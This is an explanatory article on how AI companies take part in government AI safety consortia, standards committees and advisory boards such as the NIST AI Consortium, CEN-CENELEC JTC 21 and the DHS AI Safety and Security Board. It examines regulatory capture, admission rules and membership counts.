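# Industry membership in government AI safety consortia and standard-setting bodies

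## The bodies involved and how their documents come to bind companies

Governments that want to test AI systems, or define how a careful developer should build and check them, mostly work through bodies in which AI companies take part. Some are public agencies that sign research agreements with companies. Others are private committees whose members write technical standards and vote on them. Companies take part as members, drafters, voters or funders, and the finished document will often apply to them.

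The practice is much older than AI. The main US agency involved, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates from 1901 and began with weights and measures. It is part of the Department of Commerce, and it measures things and publishes guidance but does not regulate. In January 2023 it released the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST (2023) described the framework as "a voluntary resource" in a November announcement that also invited organisations to join a new consortium on AI safety. The White House had just given NIST a list of AI tasks, and the agency expected to "rely heavily on engagement with industry and relevant stakeholders" in doing them.

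The guidance is voluntary, and companies help write it. This is often harmless, but a legislature, purchasing office or court can later attach consequences to the guidance, and by then the text is fixed.

### Five kinds of body

These bodies differ considerably in who makes the final decisions and in what they produce, though newspapers tend to call them all "standard setters".

| Kind of body | Who has the last word | What comes out |
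|---|---|---|
| Government AI institute | Officials | Test results, guidance, agreements with developers |
| Research consortium | The agency that convenes it | Methods, tools, preliminary drafts |
| Advisory committee | The agency or minister who receives the advice | Recommendations |
| Standards body | The members, by consensus and vote | Technical standards |
| Self-regulatory organisation | A board that usually includes industry, under a public regulator | Binding rules, inspections, penalties |

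A government AI institute is a team of public employees who test models and write guidance about testing. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. Its home page, now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists among its tasks voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may put national security at risk, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. In November 2026, NIST published a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that the draft is open for public comment until 22 February. The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It also tests models,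 and it relies on developers' cooperation to see them before release.

A research consortium brings outside organisations into an agency's work. The agency picks the members, and each signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the contract by which a US federal laboratory works with an outsider. The main example is the NIST AI Consortium. NIST counts more than 280 member organisations in the original consortium, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, names Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among them, along with nonprofits and state and local governments. Members contribute expertise, data and models, but in its call for new members NIST does not guarantee that it will use what they submit, and it may change the consortium's activities as government priorities change.

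An advisory committee, by contrast, only gives advice, which the agency may ignore. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most such committees. It requires an agency to keep a committee's membership fairly balanced in points of view and normally to hold its meetings in public. The National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress provided for in a 2020 law, is one example. If an agency convenes companies for joint research rather than advice, it may not have to meet these requirements.

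In a standards body, officials lose the last word altogether. These bodies are usually private, and their committees write standards by consensus and vote. Two of them matter most for AI:

- ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the AI subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission run jointly. Countries hold the votes there, each through one national body, and company employees take part as experts or delegates whom the national bodies appoint.
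- CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is a joint committee of two European standards organisations. It is drafting the standards that the European Commission requested in support of the EU's AI Act.

Government staff can join the work of such committees and argue, but they cannot overrule them.

A self-regulatory organisation goes furthest in giving an industry public functions. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokerage firms fund it, and it writes rules for them, inspects them and fines them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for advanced AI (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations). The leading AI companies would fund it, and independent technical experts and people from the open-source community would have seats on its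 board (Fortune, 2026). Companies would at first share models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

Fortune adds that no federal agency except the SEC has an express legal mandate to hand powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. That is probably too narrow, because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises the National Futures Association under a separate statute, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the reliability rules that an industry body writes for the power grid. Congress could choose a regulator other than the SEC to supervise a similar body for AI.

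A single document can pass through several of these bodies. One task group in the NIST consortium is preparing a "zero draft" on testing and evaluating AI systems. A zero draft is a preliminary standard that NIST develops as thoroughly as it can with stakeholders before submitting it to the private standards process. NIST decides what goes into the draft while it is in the consortium, but once a standards committee takes it up, the committee's members can rewrite it. A company that fails to persuade NIST's staff can therefore try again with the committee, as can a consumer group that can afford to send someone.

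### The changes of name at the US institute

The American bodies appear under several names. The US government announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, and the next day NIST called for members for the first consortium, the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC). More than 600 organisations sent letters of interest, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*.

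In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It stayed within NIST, which described it as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025). The new name dropped "Safety", but Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the move in a statement on "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", quoted by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

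The consortium kept its old name until 29 May 2026, when the agency renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and widened its aims to innovation, adoption and the promotion of American AI technology. Much of the earlier work will continue, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, and one of the six task groups is a revived group on chemical and biological security. But the emphasis has changed since 2023, when the call was for organisations "interested in AI safety". The current call is for organisations that can help build a measurement science "to promote the development of super intelligence".

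That last phrase comes from an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order covers official letters, websites, reports and policy documents but does not change statutes (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). The industry typically uses "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the order uses "Super Intelligence" for whatever federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. This definition would include, for example, a program that recommends films.

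The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The consortium is still called the NIST AI Consortium, although NIST has added the new term to the consortium's membership page, last updated on 20 October 2026. CAISI is still the more convenient name for the center because its evaluations and agreements from mid-2025 until the order appear under that name.

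Agencies have also revised old web pages, so the date on a federal page is no longer good evidence of what it said at the time. A NASA explainer from May 2024 is now titled *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024) and has a note citing Executive Order 14434. NIST's general page on AI, first published in 2017, is now headed *Super intelligence* (2017).

The renamings are mostly cosmetic, but they show that the government controls both bodies. A cabinet secretary and a president changed the center's name, and NIST rewrote the consortium's aims and asked existing members to sign an amendment. The center's task list now includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", an aim that many AI companies share. A government can therefore move a body towards industry's preferences without any company voting on the change, and membership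 rules would do little to prevent this.

### From voluntary document to obligation

The NIST framework and ISO standards do not themselves compel companies to follow them. Someone with power over a company has to require it to comply, and there are several established ways to do this.

The government can make a document binding on companies by writing it into purchasing contracts. For years, the US Department of Defense has used a contract clause that requires suppliers holding certain sensitive information to apply NIST Special Publication 800-171, a catalogue of security requirements. A supplier can refuse, but then it does not get the contract. Something similar may happen with AI. In its list of updates, NIST reports a memorandum between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. If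 purchasing officers come to rely on those evaluations, CAISI's choice of test will affect which models agencies buy, even though no law requires developers to take the test.

Legislators can also refer to a standard in a law. The EU's AI Act does this in a strong form. Once the Commission has cited a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A company may prove compliance another way, but then it has to show for itself that its product meets all of those requirements.

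A safe harbour is gentler because it offers protection to companies that follow a document. Under an AI law Texas passed in 2025, a company can escape liability if it finds a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. In autumn 2023, the White House had assigned NIST to write a generative AI companion to its Risk Management Framework. NIST published the resulting profile in 2024 as voluntary guidance, and within a year Texas had made it part of a legal defence.

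Courts can reach a similar result without legislation. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is useful evidence of what careful firms do. If a developer skipped a test that NIST recommends, the plaintiff's lawyer will probably raise the omission. Complying with a standard helps the defendant but does not conclusively prove reasonable care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for sending them to sea without working radio receivers, even though most of the trade did without them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may fall short of reasonable care. The same reasoning could apply to an overly lenient standard that an industry wrote for itself.

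The last route is through private contracts. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies created a security standard for handling payment card data, and shops that take cards must follow it because their contracts with banks or payment processors require it. In most places, no statute requires this. A hospital or bank buying AI software could similarly ask its supplier for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI within an organisation.

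These routes give companies different reasons to care about the wording. If a document is likely to become a safe harbour, a firm benefits from a text it can comply with cheaply and still be protected. If the document may end up in government contracts, an established supplier might well prefer costly requirements that smaller rivals cannot meet. A firm worried about lawsuits has reason to keep the text vague, since a plaintiff could cite a precise test against it. Companies may therefore push for stricter standards as well as weaker ones, and a demanding standard does not prove that industry had little influence on it.

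Drafters often cannot tell how their text will come to bind companies, or whether it will. The Generative AI Profile, for example, predates the Texas statute. Bodies therefore have reason to settle who decides, and how, before drafting starts, even for documents that look purely advisory. Excluding companies would not solve much, because they hold the models and much of the knowledge of how those models behave. The practical question is which rules let a body use companies' knowledge without handing them its decisions.

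## What companies contribute and how they can capture a body

A government body that tests AI systems or writes guidance about them needs several things that companies have: models before their release, computing power to run them, records of what has gone wrong, engineers, and knowledge of which requirements a developer can carry out. Giving companies seats is one way to get these things, but there is another way to get most of them.

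### What each contribution requires

Outsiders need a company's help to test its unreleased model. Giving the company a committee seat doesn't provide access to the model, and an institute can get access without offering a seat, through a contract or a law that requires the company to provide it. Nguyen and colleagues write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies in the United States currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Only a legal duty would stop a company that dislikes the results from refusing access next time.

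An agency that accepts computing power as a gift from a member company has some reason to keep that company content. The agency can avoid this by renting it, since it would then owe the supplier only a fee.

Companies that share incident data voluntarily will tend to leave out the embarrassing cases, so a legal duty to report works better. The EU's AI Act imposes one for serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Industry membership helps mainly after an incident is reported, when people who know the system work out why it failed.

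Engineers are harder to obtain. Nguyen and colleagues call people who can test advanced models in a scientifically valid way the scarcest resource, and say this expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. An agency can hire some of them if it can pay enough. But the methods for testing AI are unsettled, and much of the work is trial and error, preferably done with people who built the system. This is the best argument for a research consortium with company members, but it doesn't show that those engineers need a vote on the resulting guidance.

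An agency can learn what developers are able to implement by asking them, without giving them committee seats. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, had no seats to offer when they interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, including the model developer Mistral, about how they were coping with the planned standards for the AI Act. Agencies can also learn this through public comment periods, but a comment usually arrives once, on a nearly finished draft, and the drafter cannot easily ask what would happen if a paragraph changed, whereas a committee member may be able to answer that in a minute.

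The European Commission (2025) defended the company majority on JTC 21, the European committee writing standards for the AI Act, by citing the need for expertise. It called the majority "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical". The need for expertise is a good reason to hear from companies, but a weaker reason to give them most of the seats.

### What counts as capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, and in AI these are dominant companies with a stake in the answer. If the companies' interests then prevail over the public's, critics call this regulatory capture.

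The idea of regulatory capture owes much to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Regulation can raise profits, for example by keeping newcomers out. A few firms share the gain, so each has good reason to spend money on securing it, while the cost is spread over millions of customers who barely notice their share. Politicians need votes and money, so they tend to supply what the organised group wants. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

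Stigler also held that researchers should infer a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014) reject this inference in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Almost any regulation makes somebody better off, so researchers who look for winners will nearly always find them. A rule that suits an industry may also survive through inertia or because the public likes it.

Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" to the benefit of the companies it covers, where those companies deliberately brought this about. Someone who alleges it should do three things:

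- set out a model of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the move and acted on that intent, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

This standard is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline market, probably comes closest, but even there they question the proof of intent. They accept that their test will miss some capture, but they think false diagnoses are currently the more common error.

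They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces a rule's benefit, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the rule, or with a complete replacement. A testing guide that omits one inconvenient test may therefore still be worth having.

The first condition is difficult to apply to AI bodies. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket looking for the public interest in statutes. This works fairly well for JTC 21, because the AI Act states its aims. It works less well for the NIST AI Consortium, because NIST itself rewrote the consortium's aims in May 2026. Another problem, which Engstrom (2013) stresses, is that a claim of capture depends on what the body would have decided without the industry's influence. The consortium's new aims probably please many AI companies. But the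 change does not meet the test for capture without evidence that companies sought it and helped bring it about, since a government can favour innovation for its own reasons.

Seat counts are also not enough to show that companies have captured a body. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21, with 55% from companies and consultancies and 9% from civil society (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). The Commission put the total at more than 200 experts. These figures show who had the opportunity to shape the text, but not what members proposed, whether they agreed with one another, or what the standard would otherwise have said. Counts can also understate influence, because a company with one seat may settle the matter early by choosing the subject or writing the draft.

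Accusations of capture deserve similar caution. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* examined 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. It found that even with a common definition, interest groups in the same proceeding disagreed about whether capture had occurred, and that groups which had missed their goals were more likely to allege it. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes industry interests using the accusation to oppose regulation.

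### How companies can shift a body's decisions

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, relied on 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, mostly in the United States, held in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

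| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it as important (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| The status of industry experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Obstructing procedures | 1 |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 |

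These numbers reflect expert opinion and do not measure how often companies used a channel or whether it worked. The sample was not random, and the table probably prompted some of the answers. Most interviewees did not believe companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Most worried about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition.

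None of the experts thought companies were seeking capture through the structure of regulatory institutions. That view may be out of date, because in July 2026 the head of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body, which would be such a structure, whatever its merits.

The more recent *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tactics. It lists 27 mechanisms and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but the count is weak support for that. A quarter of the articles came from a collection that researchers had compiled on the subject. Two people labelled each article separately. Before discussing their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues also say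 they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Their list is more useful as a guide to where to look for it.

Seven mechanisms of company influence matter most in a consortium or standards committee. One is setting the agenda, which determines what members debate. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy tying its safeguards to the dangers of its models, and leading companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought such announcements essentially set the agenda for regulation. Another complained that police and military uses were ignored because of the focus on generated text and images. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that company influence over the agenda is not always harmful. A developer may be the first to notice a real danger, for example. A list of the topics a body considered and dropped would help outsiders judge whether the influence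 was harmful.

A company that supplies the first draft gains a similar advantage, because everyone else then has to argue for changes. In *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, Bitkom, a German digital industry trade association, urged the Commission to rely on existing industry practices wherever possible. This has some merit, because companies have already tried these practices, but the practices also cost nothing extra to the companies that follow them. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their current practices into regulation so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up.

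Standards work can take years, and companies may outlast unpaid members. For *A peek into European standards making for AI*, Gornet and Herman (2024) attended meetings of JTC 21 and interviewed 16 standards experts. Gornet (2025) reports in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society struggle to find the time and money. Staff of the consumer organisation ANEC explain in the European AI Fund's *Interview with Chiara Giovannini & Liz Coll, ANEC* that it recruited its expert for the committee with help from a charitable fund, and that it can join discussions but not vote.

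A later shortcut may have made this disadvantage worse. In October 2025 the technical boards above JTC 21 asked it to form a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that leaders of several of the standards projects objected and asked for the consensus process back. Choosing experts who are already active probably favours those whose employers pay them to take part. This is a reason to ask who sat in the drafting group, though it does not prove that companies gained from the change.

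Companies can also control what information a body receives. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies tend to publicise favourable examples of AI use. Companies can instead overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and found little evidence of it. Comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, and comments from civil society contained 2.3 times as many.

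However, the study counted references to sources, so it would miss a company's own measurements if they were given without a citation. It also leaves out private meetings and cannot detect what a company withheld. In a consortium, withholding is probably the greater danger, because the other members have no way of knowing that a test result exists.

Officials can come to share companies' outlook without anyone planning it. They may give extra weight to a famous executive's views, or come to see a problem the way the engineers they meet every month see it. Career moves strengthen these ties. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, took a role at Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements, according to Wei and colleagues. Birhane and colleagues found ten broadly similar career moves in the articles they examined,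 six of them in the United States. Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much such moves already mattered in AI policy, though several expected them to matter more once rules were in force.

Carpenter and Moss think this sort of evidence justifies only suspicion. They compare it to a bitter argument between a father and son a few days before someone murders the father. The argument would make the son a suspect but would not convict him. A shared outlook fits their test especially badly, because it can change decisions without any intent by the industry. The public may lose just as much, so a body has reason to guard against it even if nobody could prove capture.

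Dilution is easier to see, since outsiders can compare successive drafts if a body publishes them. Birhane and colleagues say that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies advised on, grew weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights became optional. Comparing drafts doesn't show who was responsible for the changes, however, and Birhane and colleagues say that the Commission's president was also calling for deregulation.

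A standard can be weak from the start if it sets no threshold that a system must meet. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of accuracy under the AI Act. The relevant standard offers metrics and methods, but the paper finds no threshold at which a system is accurate enough to sell. Companies would have reason to like that. Gornet's more innocent explanation is that standards organisations keep their texts general to avoid difficult choices about values.

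Companies can benefit from delays to a standard if their legal duties don't apply until it is ready. Bitkom asked for 24 more months before the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply, arguing that the standards were not progressing fast enough. In one of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, the possibility came up that some companies were deliberately slowing down AI standards bodies. Other causes are also plausible. Gornet and Herman heard of a general shortage of experts, and Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, points to the size of the task and disputes over working methods. A company that asks for more time may also be right that it cannot comply yet. Minutes recording who raised which objection, and when, would help show whether companies were obstructing a standard or the people writing it had too much work.

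### The case for company members

Companies sometimes ask for strict standards. One person Wei and colleagues interviewed thought some companies sincerely supported putting public health and safety first. A developer that already spends heavily on testing also has an interest in making its rivals do the same, and the public may benefit from the added testing.

Strict rules can favour large companies at the public's expense. The Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises economist Sam Peltzman's point that large, established firms can handle the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far better than small innovators. Peltzman also observes that the US banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market.

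There is less evidence that AI companies are pursuing this advantage. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades, and that large companies have instead often used existing rules to their advantage. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars. That seems right for the largest developers, but paperwork could be a substantial cost for a small company that adapts an existing model.

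Many companies support regulation much less in private than in public, according to Wei and colleagues, so a company's public support is weak evidence of its motives. The wording it proposes is better evidence. If a proposed requirement would force large changes on smaller rivals but none on the company itself, the committee should ask what the requirement does for safety.

Rival companies can expose each other's self-serving clauses. A developer that lets anyone download its models will object to a requirement that only closed developers can meet. Companies that buy AI systems have reason to resist wording that moves the developer's duties onto them. But competitors all save money if tests are cheap, and most would like to keep bad results confidential and limit their liability. Even if the companies haven't formed a cartel, trade associations can present this common ground as an industry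 consensus. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that governments are often very deferential to such a consensus.

Competitors therefore protect themselves from one another better than they protect the public. A committee also needs members with no stake in selling AI, although they may have interests of their own. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists education, health care, law and the media among the fields whose established groups AI may threaten, and these groups could also try to sway a regulator. Carpenter and Moss likewise accept that trade unions or activists can capture a regulation.

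The remaining argument is that standards written without implementers go unused. This is a serious risk when guidance is voluntary, because developers can ignore it if it is impossible to follow. The risk is smaller if a law rewards compliance, because companies then have a reason to make the standard work. Including companies also does not guarantee a usable standard. They had a majority on JTC 21, yet its standards ran late, and Gornet warned that the main one might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements.

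Engineers can tell a committee whether a test gives the same result twice and how much it costs to run. They have no special authority on how many mistakes the public should accept from a system that screens job applicants, but a standard that sets an error threshold would decide that. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, want the European Commission to take charge of standards for digital products that attract significant political disagreement. It would use "common specifications", technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. Companies could still test the drafts and comment on them, but they would not vote on the result.

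## Admitting members, counting them and paying for those who cannot pay

A government body that wants companies as members has to decide who else may join and on what terms. These decisions largely determine how many of the members will have a commercial interest in the result.

### Choices at admission

Any organisation that can contribute expertise, products, data or models may apply to join the NIST AI Consortium through its open call. NIST estimates that the application form takes about five minutes. It screens the applicants, accepts complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis, and expects to review new ones about twice a year.

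An open call doesn't guarantee admission. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) said that NIST would notify applicants whether it had selected or declined them. Only about 220 of the 600 or more applicants were on the first membership list in February 2024. Some others joined later, and some may have decided not to sign. NIST then closed the consortium to new members. In early 2025 NIST (2024) still expected to reopen applications that year, but it didn't do so until May 2026. A group founded in spring 2024 therefore had to wait about two years to apply.

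The entry requirement also affects who applies. NIST lists eleven fields of expertise that members may offer, most of them technical. A trade union could apply under "workforce skills", but a group that handles consumer complaints would have to present its knowledge under one of the other fields, probably governance.

Suppose 60 companies, 25 universities and 15 public-interest groups apply to join a new body whose members vote. The same 100 applicants can produce very different bodies.

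| Admission rule | Members | Company share of members | Company share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone, with one vote each | 100 | 60% | 60% |
| Admit the first 50 to apply, of whom 40 are companies | 50 | 80% | 80% |
| Officials choose ten from each group | 30 | 33% | 33% |
| Admit everyone, but only those who pay $150,000 may vote (12 companies and one university pay) | 100 | 60% | 92% |

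The second rule favours organisations with staff who watch for government announcements, and these are mostly companies. The third produces the most balanced membership but gives officials a lot of power, because they choose which public-interest groups to admit and can prefer agreeable ones.

The fourth rule is common in industry foundations. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a Linux Foundation project that hosts shared technology for AI agents, charges $10,000 for Silver membership, which lets a member join working groups. Gold costs $200,000 and lets a member nominate someone for a shared seat on the governing board. Platinum costs $350,000 and guarantees a seat. Fees like these are reasonable for funding shared software, but a government body that copied them would be selling influence over public guidance.

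Membership tiers can also limit the role of companies. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considered whether AI companies should join this network of government institutes. It suggested that they might be observers only, taking part in particular working groups, because fuller membership could cause "real or perceived industry capture". It suggested a similar status for some Chinese researchers and organisations. Observer status seems a good fit for companies that mainly contribute technical knowledge.

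A body must also decide whether to admit organisations or individuals. NIST admits only organisations, so an independent researcher has to find an employer or university willing to join. The rule makes members' interests easier to identify and stops a company from enrolling twenty employees as twenty members. Corporate groups can still appear more than once. The current list includes GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, as well as the medical equipment maker Beckman Coulter and its owner, Danaher.

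NIST encourages foreign organisations to apply. Current members of its consortium include the University of Genova and Citadel AI, a Japanese company that makes tools for testing AI systems. Foreign members also widen the range of public-interest groups, with the Centre for the Governance of AI from Britain and SaferAI from France. A consortium limited to domestic members is easier to tie to national policy, but in a small country a few large companies may then make up most of the industry membership.

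### The members of the NIST consortium

The inaugural list that NIST published in February 2024 has 225 lines. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, appears twice, and the University of Oklahoma and the University at Buffalo each appear as two separate units. Counting each of these once leaves 222 organisations. The classification below follows these rules:

- An AI developer is a company that trains its own large language models or other generative models. There are 17: Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, Databricks, Google, Hugging Face, IBM, Imbue, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Salesforce and Stability AI.
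- Other companies include hospitals and health plans, even non-profit ones, because they come to the consortium mainly as users of AI.
- Consultancies include law firms, auditors and certification companies. Trade associations are bodies that mainly represent or serve companies in an industry.
- Universities include their research laboratories and policy centres.
- Civil society covers the remaining non-profits, including research institutes and professional societies.
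- Public bodies are government agencies and authorities.

| Category | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 17 | 8% |
| Other companies | 80 | 36% |
| Trade associations and consultancies | 33 | 15% |
| Universities | 36 | 16% |
| Civil society and unions | 52 | 23% |
| Public bodies | 4 | 2% |

Another person might well classify some of the smaller firms differently, but moving a firm from "other companies" to "consultancies" would not change the industry total. Whether to count organisations that depend on companies as industry matters more. Companies alone make up 44% of the members. Adding the 22 consultancies brings the industry share to 54%, and adding the 11 trade associations as well brings it to 59%.

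There is a good case for including trade associations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. All four are also members of the consortium, so the forum gives them another voice in it.

Some non-profits are harder to classify. LF AI & Data, which supports open-source AI projects, charges companies up to $170,000 a year for its top level of membership. Six others take membership fees or donations from companies: the Coalition for Health AI, EqualAI, the Future of Privacy Forum, MLCommons, the Partnership on AI and the Responsible AI Institute. Counting all seven as industry raises the share to 62%. That is probably too high, since an organisation can take a company's money and still disagree with it. But somebody could fairly report either 44% or 62% from the same list, depending on which figure they wanted, so any published share should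 come with its coding rules.

Only about a dozen of the 52 civil society members speak mainly for workers, consumers or particular communities. Many of the others are research organisations, such as RAND and SRI International, or groups that study the dangers of advanced AI, such as METR and Redwood Research. They may have no commercial stake in the outcome, but they don't represent the people AI systems affect. The only union body was the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, which belongs to the main American trade union federation, and NIST listed it as a provisional member.

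The industry category is mixed too. It includes ten banks, card networks and investment firms, which mostly buy AI systems and may want developers to take more responsibility when those systems fail. It also includes Beck's Superior Hybrids, a seed company that has the same weight as Google in a head count.

The consortium grew from about 200 members at its launch to about 280, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST's public member list, as updated on 20 October 2026, has only 187 organisations (190 lines, with three universities listed twice). NIST gives no reason for the fall. One likely cause is the amended agreement that existing members had to sign in 2026, which some may not have signed.

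Counted by the same rules, companies, consultancies and trade associations make up 59% of current members, the same share as in 2024. Universities have risen from 16% to 22%, while civil society has fallen from 23% to 18%. The AFL-CIO institute is no longer listed, which leaves no union body among the members. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, Data & Society and the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS are also gone. NIST should explain these absences, but they aren't evidence that it removed critics, because Stanford, Princeton, Hugging Face and Visa are missing too, and the new members include Black in AI and the World Privacy Forum.

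### The Homeland Security board

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise its secretary on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, pipelines and airports. The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, chose the members without an open call. They served two-year terms, but the secretary could remove them at any time.

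The founding notice, DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), called for "a balanced membership" and allowed up to 35 members. Mayorkas exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, citing the sensitivity of its subject, so the act's requirements on balance and open meetings did not apply. The members were "representative members", who speak for an organisation or interest, rather than special government employees, who must follow federal conflict-of-interest rules.

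SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) lists the board's first 22 members. Thirteen were chief executives. Ten of them led technology firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and NVIDIA, and the other three led Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and Northrop Grumman. The remaining nine members were four leaders of non-profits, three public officials, a Stanford professor and a Brookings Institution researcher, and none of the 22 came from a trade union.

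Critics immediately objected to the board's lineup. Timnit Gebru, who founded a research institute that studies the harms of AI, wrote that "foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement", according to an Ars Technica article that Creative Collaboration reposted as *Critics question tech-heavy lineup of new Homeland Security AI safety board* (2024). ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* reported complaints from others that open-source developers had no seat.

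Thirteen of the board's 22 members (59%) came from industry, the same share as in the NIST consortium when trade associations and consultancies count as industry. The board drew sharper criticism partly because its company members were the heads of firms that sell AI, whereas most of the consortium's industry members were not AI developers. Chief executives are also an odd choice for technical advice. They can commit their companies to act, which helps if the board's purpose is to get recommendations adopted, but they rarely know how a particular model fails.

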